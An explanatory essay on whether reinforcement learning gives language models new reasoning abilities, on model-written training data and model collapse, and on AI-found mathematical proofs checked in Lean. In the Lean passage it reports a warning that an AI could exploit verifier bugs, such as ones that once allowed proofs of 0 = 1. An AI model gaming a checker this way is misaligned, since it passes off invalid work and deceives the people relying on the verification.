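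No known system has become generally capable through experience alone. This supports Karpathy's view of how to start, but it doesn't show how far a model can go afterwards.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at choosing among things it could already do, its abilities are still limited by its text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. For a model whose chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of solving a problem within *k* attempts is

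1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, though it would probably look incapable if it got only one.

The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt at each problem, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. When the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems that it rarely got right, they found valid reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain its success. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made good answers more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning, and had eliminated some approaches that occasionally worked. Training on solutions from a stronger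 model, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

Other papers have found the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning raised a model's success rate with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered it with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning, and the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts.

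The change to the model's behaviour can also be small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, let a base model write its own solutions to AIME problems, but used the reinforcement-trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised the score from 10.0% to 18.4%, almost as high as the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" alone raised its score to 13.2%.

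Most of the replies come from experiments in which researchers controlled all of the model's pretraining data. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small network on strings of letters and rules for replacing them, with no human text. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right single letter. The hardest strings took too many steps to fit within the output limit, so the model had to find shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model can turn "bae" straight into "a". The pretraining data contained no such combined steps, but the model discovered and reused them. After this training, it could solve the hardest strings within 16 attempts, while the base model had failed on all of them in 1,024 attempts.

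Here reinforcement learning did build something new, but from pieces that pretraining had supplied. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain why the two sides get different results. They pretrained small models on artificial problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic steps. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models more reliable, but did not expand the range of problems they could solve within 128 attempts. Practice on problems of 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what they had seen, let them solve problems they could not solve before. Practice on much harder problems helped little because the models almost never succeeded.

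They also tested problems with familiar arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. If the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over, but 1% was enough. If large models behave the same way, reinforcement learning can carry a skill over to a subject only if that subject makes up at least a small share of the pretraining text.

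A little outside help can raise the limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model almost never solved and showed it a stronger model's solutions to 20 of them before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

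The dispute matters less for long tasks. Suppose a task requires 100 correct decisions and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its accuracy on each decision to 99%, it will succeed 37% of the time. The base model had this ability only in the sense that a random typist has the ability to write any proof. This may be why agents, which take many steps, provide some of the better evidence for new abilities. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) states that reinforcement learning has made some long tasks possible that earlier models could not do with any amount of computation. *KARL* (2026) reports that its agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen, although the base models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed more than sixteen to catch up.

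### Can models write their own training text?

A model can write far more text than people can, but its writing is not an independent source of facts. Suppose that a model's training text never mentions where a certain village is. The model could write a thousand pages about the village, but they would depend only on the training text and on random numbers, so they couldn't reveal its location. Information theory makes this a general rule:

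information about the world in a model's writing ≤ information about the world in what it learned from

Model-written text can still be useful, because it can put the same facts in a form that is easier to learn from. The Chinese company Moonshot tested this while training its Kimi K2 model in 2025, by having a model rewrite encyclopedia text in ten different ways. A model trained once on the ten versions scored 29% on a test of factual questions, compared with 24% for one trained ten times on the original.

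The danger is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the variety of the original data. Suppose that a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of human writing, and a model writes a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the word is missing is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

If a sample of one model's text happens to lack a rare word, a model trained only on that sample can't learn the word, and neither can any later model in the chain. Rare words, facts and opinions disappear first. Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by repeatedly training a small language model on its predecessor's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

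Collapse happens most clearly when each generation's data replace the data before. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied the alternative in 2024, which is to keep the original data and add to them. In a simple statistical model where the first generation has an error of *c*, the error after *n* generations is

replacing the data: *n* × *c*

keeping all the data: at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/*n*²) × *c*, which never exceeds 1.65 × *c*

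Their experiments with language models showed the same difference. This is reassuring because developers still have their copies of the older web. But Dohmatob and colleagues argued later that year that even a small fixed share of poor generated text can stop a model from benefiting from more data. Models also lose variety without a series of models each trained on the previous one's output. Karpathy, for example, complained to Patel that ChatGPT seemed to have only about three jokes.

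Checking a model's attempts adds information from outside the model. If only one in 1,000 attempted proofs is right, a program that finds it adds about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) that the model's writing alone didn't contain. When the check is an experiment, those bits are new information about the world. In mathematics they follow from the axioms, so in principle they aren't new, but finding out which arguments are valid still takes work. A model can then train on the proofs that passed, which may be better than anything in its original text.

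The check has to be reliable. Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) noted on November 20 that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result that came with a Lean proof, while several without one had been withdrawn. He also warned that past bugs in Lean had allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that an AI could exploit such bugs if developers don't fix them. Javed's objection that a human expert must decide which generated data is good therefore doesn't apply to formal mathematics, but it still applies to subjects with no such program.

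### Mathematics that nobody had written down

Even before reinforcement learning became important, there were reasons to think that models trained to predict what people write could become better than people. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023 that text can be much harder to predict than to write. Anyone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that has to predict the primes from the product must factor it. In 2024, researchers at Harvard trained a model only on chess games by players rated up to 1,000, yet it could play at a level of about 1,500. Players make different mistakes, so a model that picks the most popular move can avoid many of them.

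The results of 2026 go much further. In May an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof by an AI model. People substantially improved on the result within weeks. OpenAI released 372 more results on October 6, which Aaronson (2026) describes in *The Mathocalypse* as one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Days later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking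 wine in my kitchen*.

A result about multiplying tables of numbers is an especially good test of whether models only repeat what people think. Multiplying two *n* by *n* tables in the obvious way takes about *n*³ steps, and mathematicians have looked for faster methods since the 1960s. Many experts were extremely confident that the exponent could be brought down to 2, or as close to it as anyone liked, so a system that could only reflect expert opinion would have answered 2. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's models found a method with an exponent of 9/4 and then proved that no method can do better.

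So systems that began with human text can exceed human ability, at least in mathematics. But their proofs still draw on that text. People posed the problems, and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, found that OpenAI's proof relied heavily on earlier papers, often without explaining why their results applied. She also found a completely new construction in it, which she called "some alien craziness". We can't tell from the results how much of this came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

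They also leave open how far such progress extends beyond mathematics. Aaronson observes that AI has overtaken people who care about "solving crisply-stated problems". A computer can check a proof without waiting for events in the world, but an AI health adviser that learns from its patients' heart rates may wait months for a score, and an AI historian may never get one. Silver and Sutton are right that the world is full of measurements, but many of them are slow, expensive or only loosely related to what people want.

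The mathematics offers a hint of this limit. Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether anyone can follow it. Moshkovitz described the Unique Games paper as "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The model had gone beyond human work in the part that a program could check, but its explanation was worse than what a good mathematician would have written.
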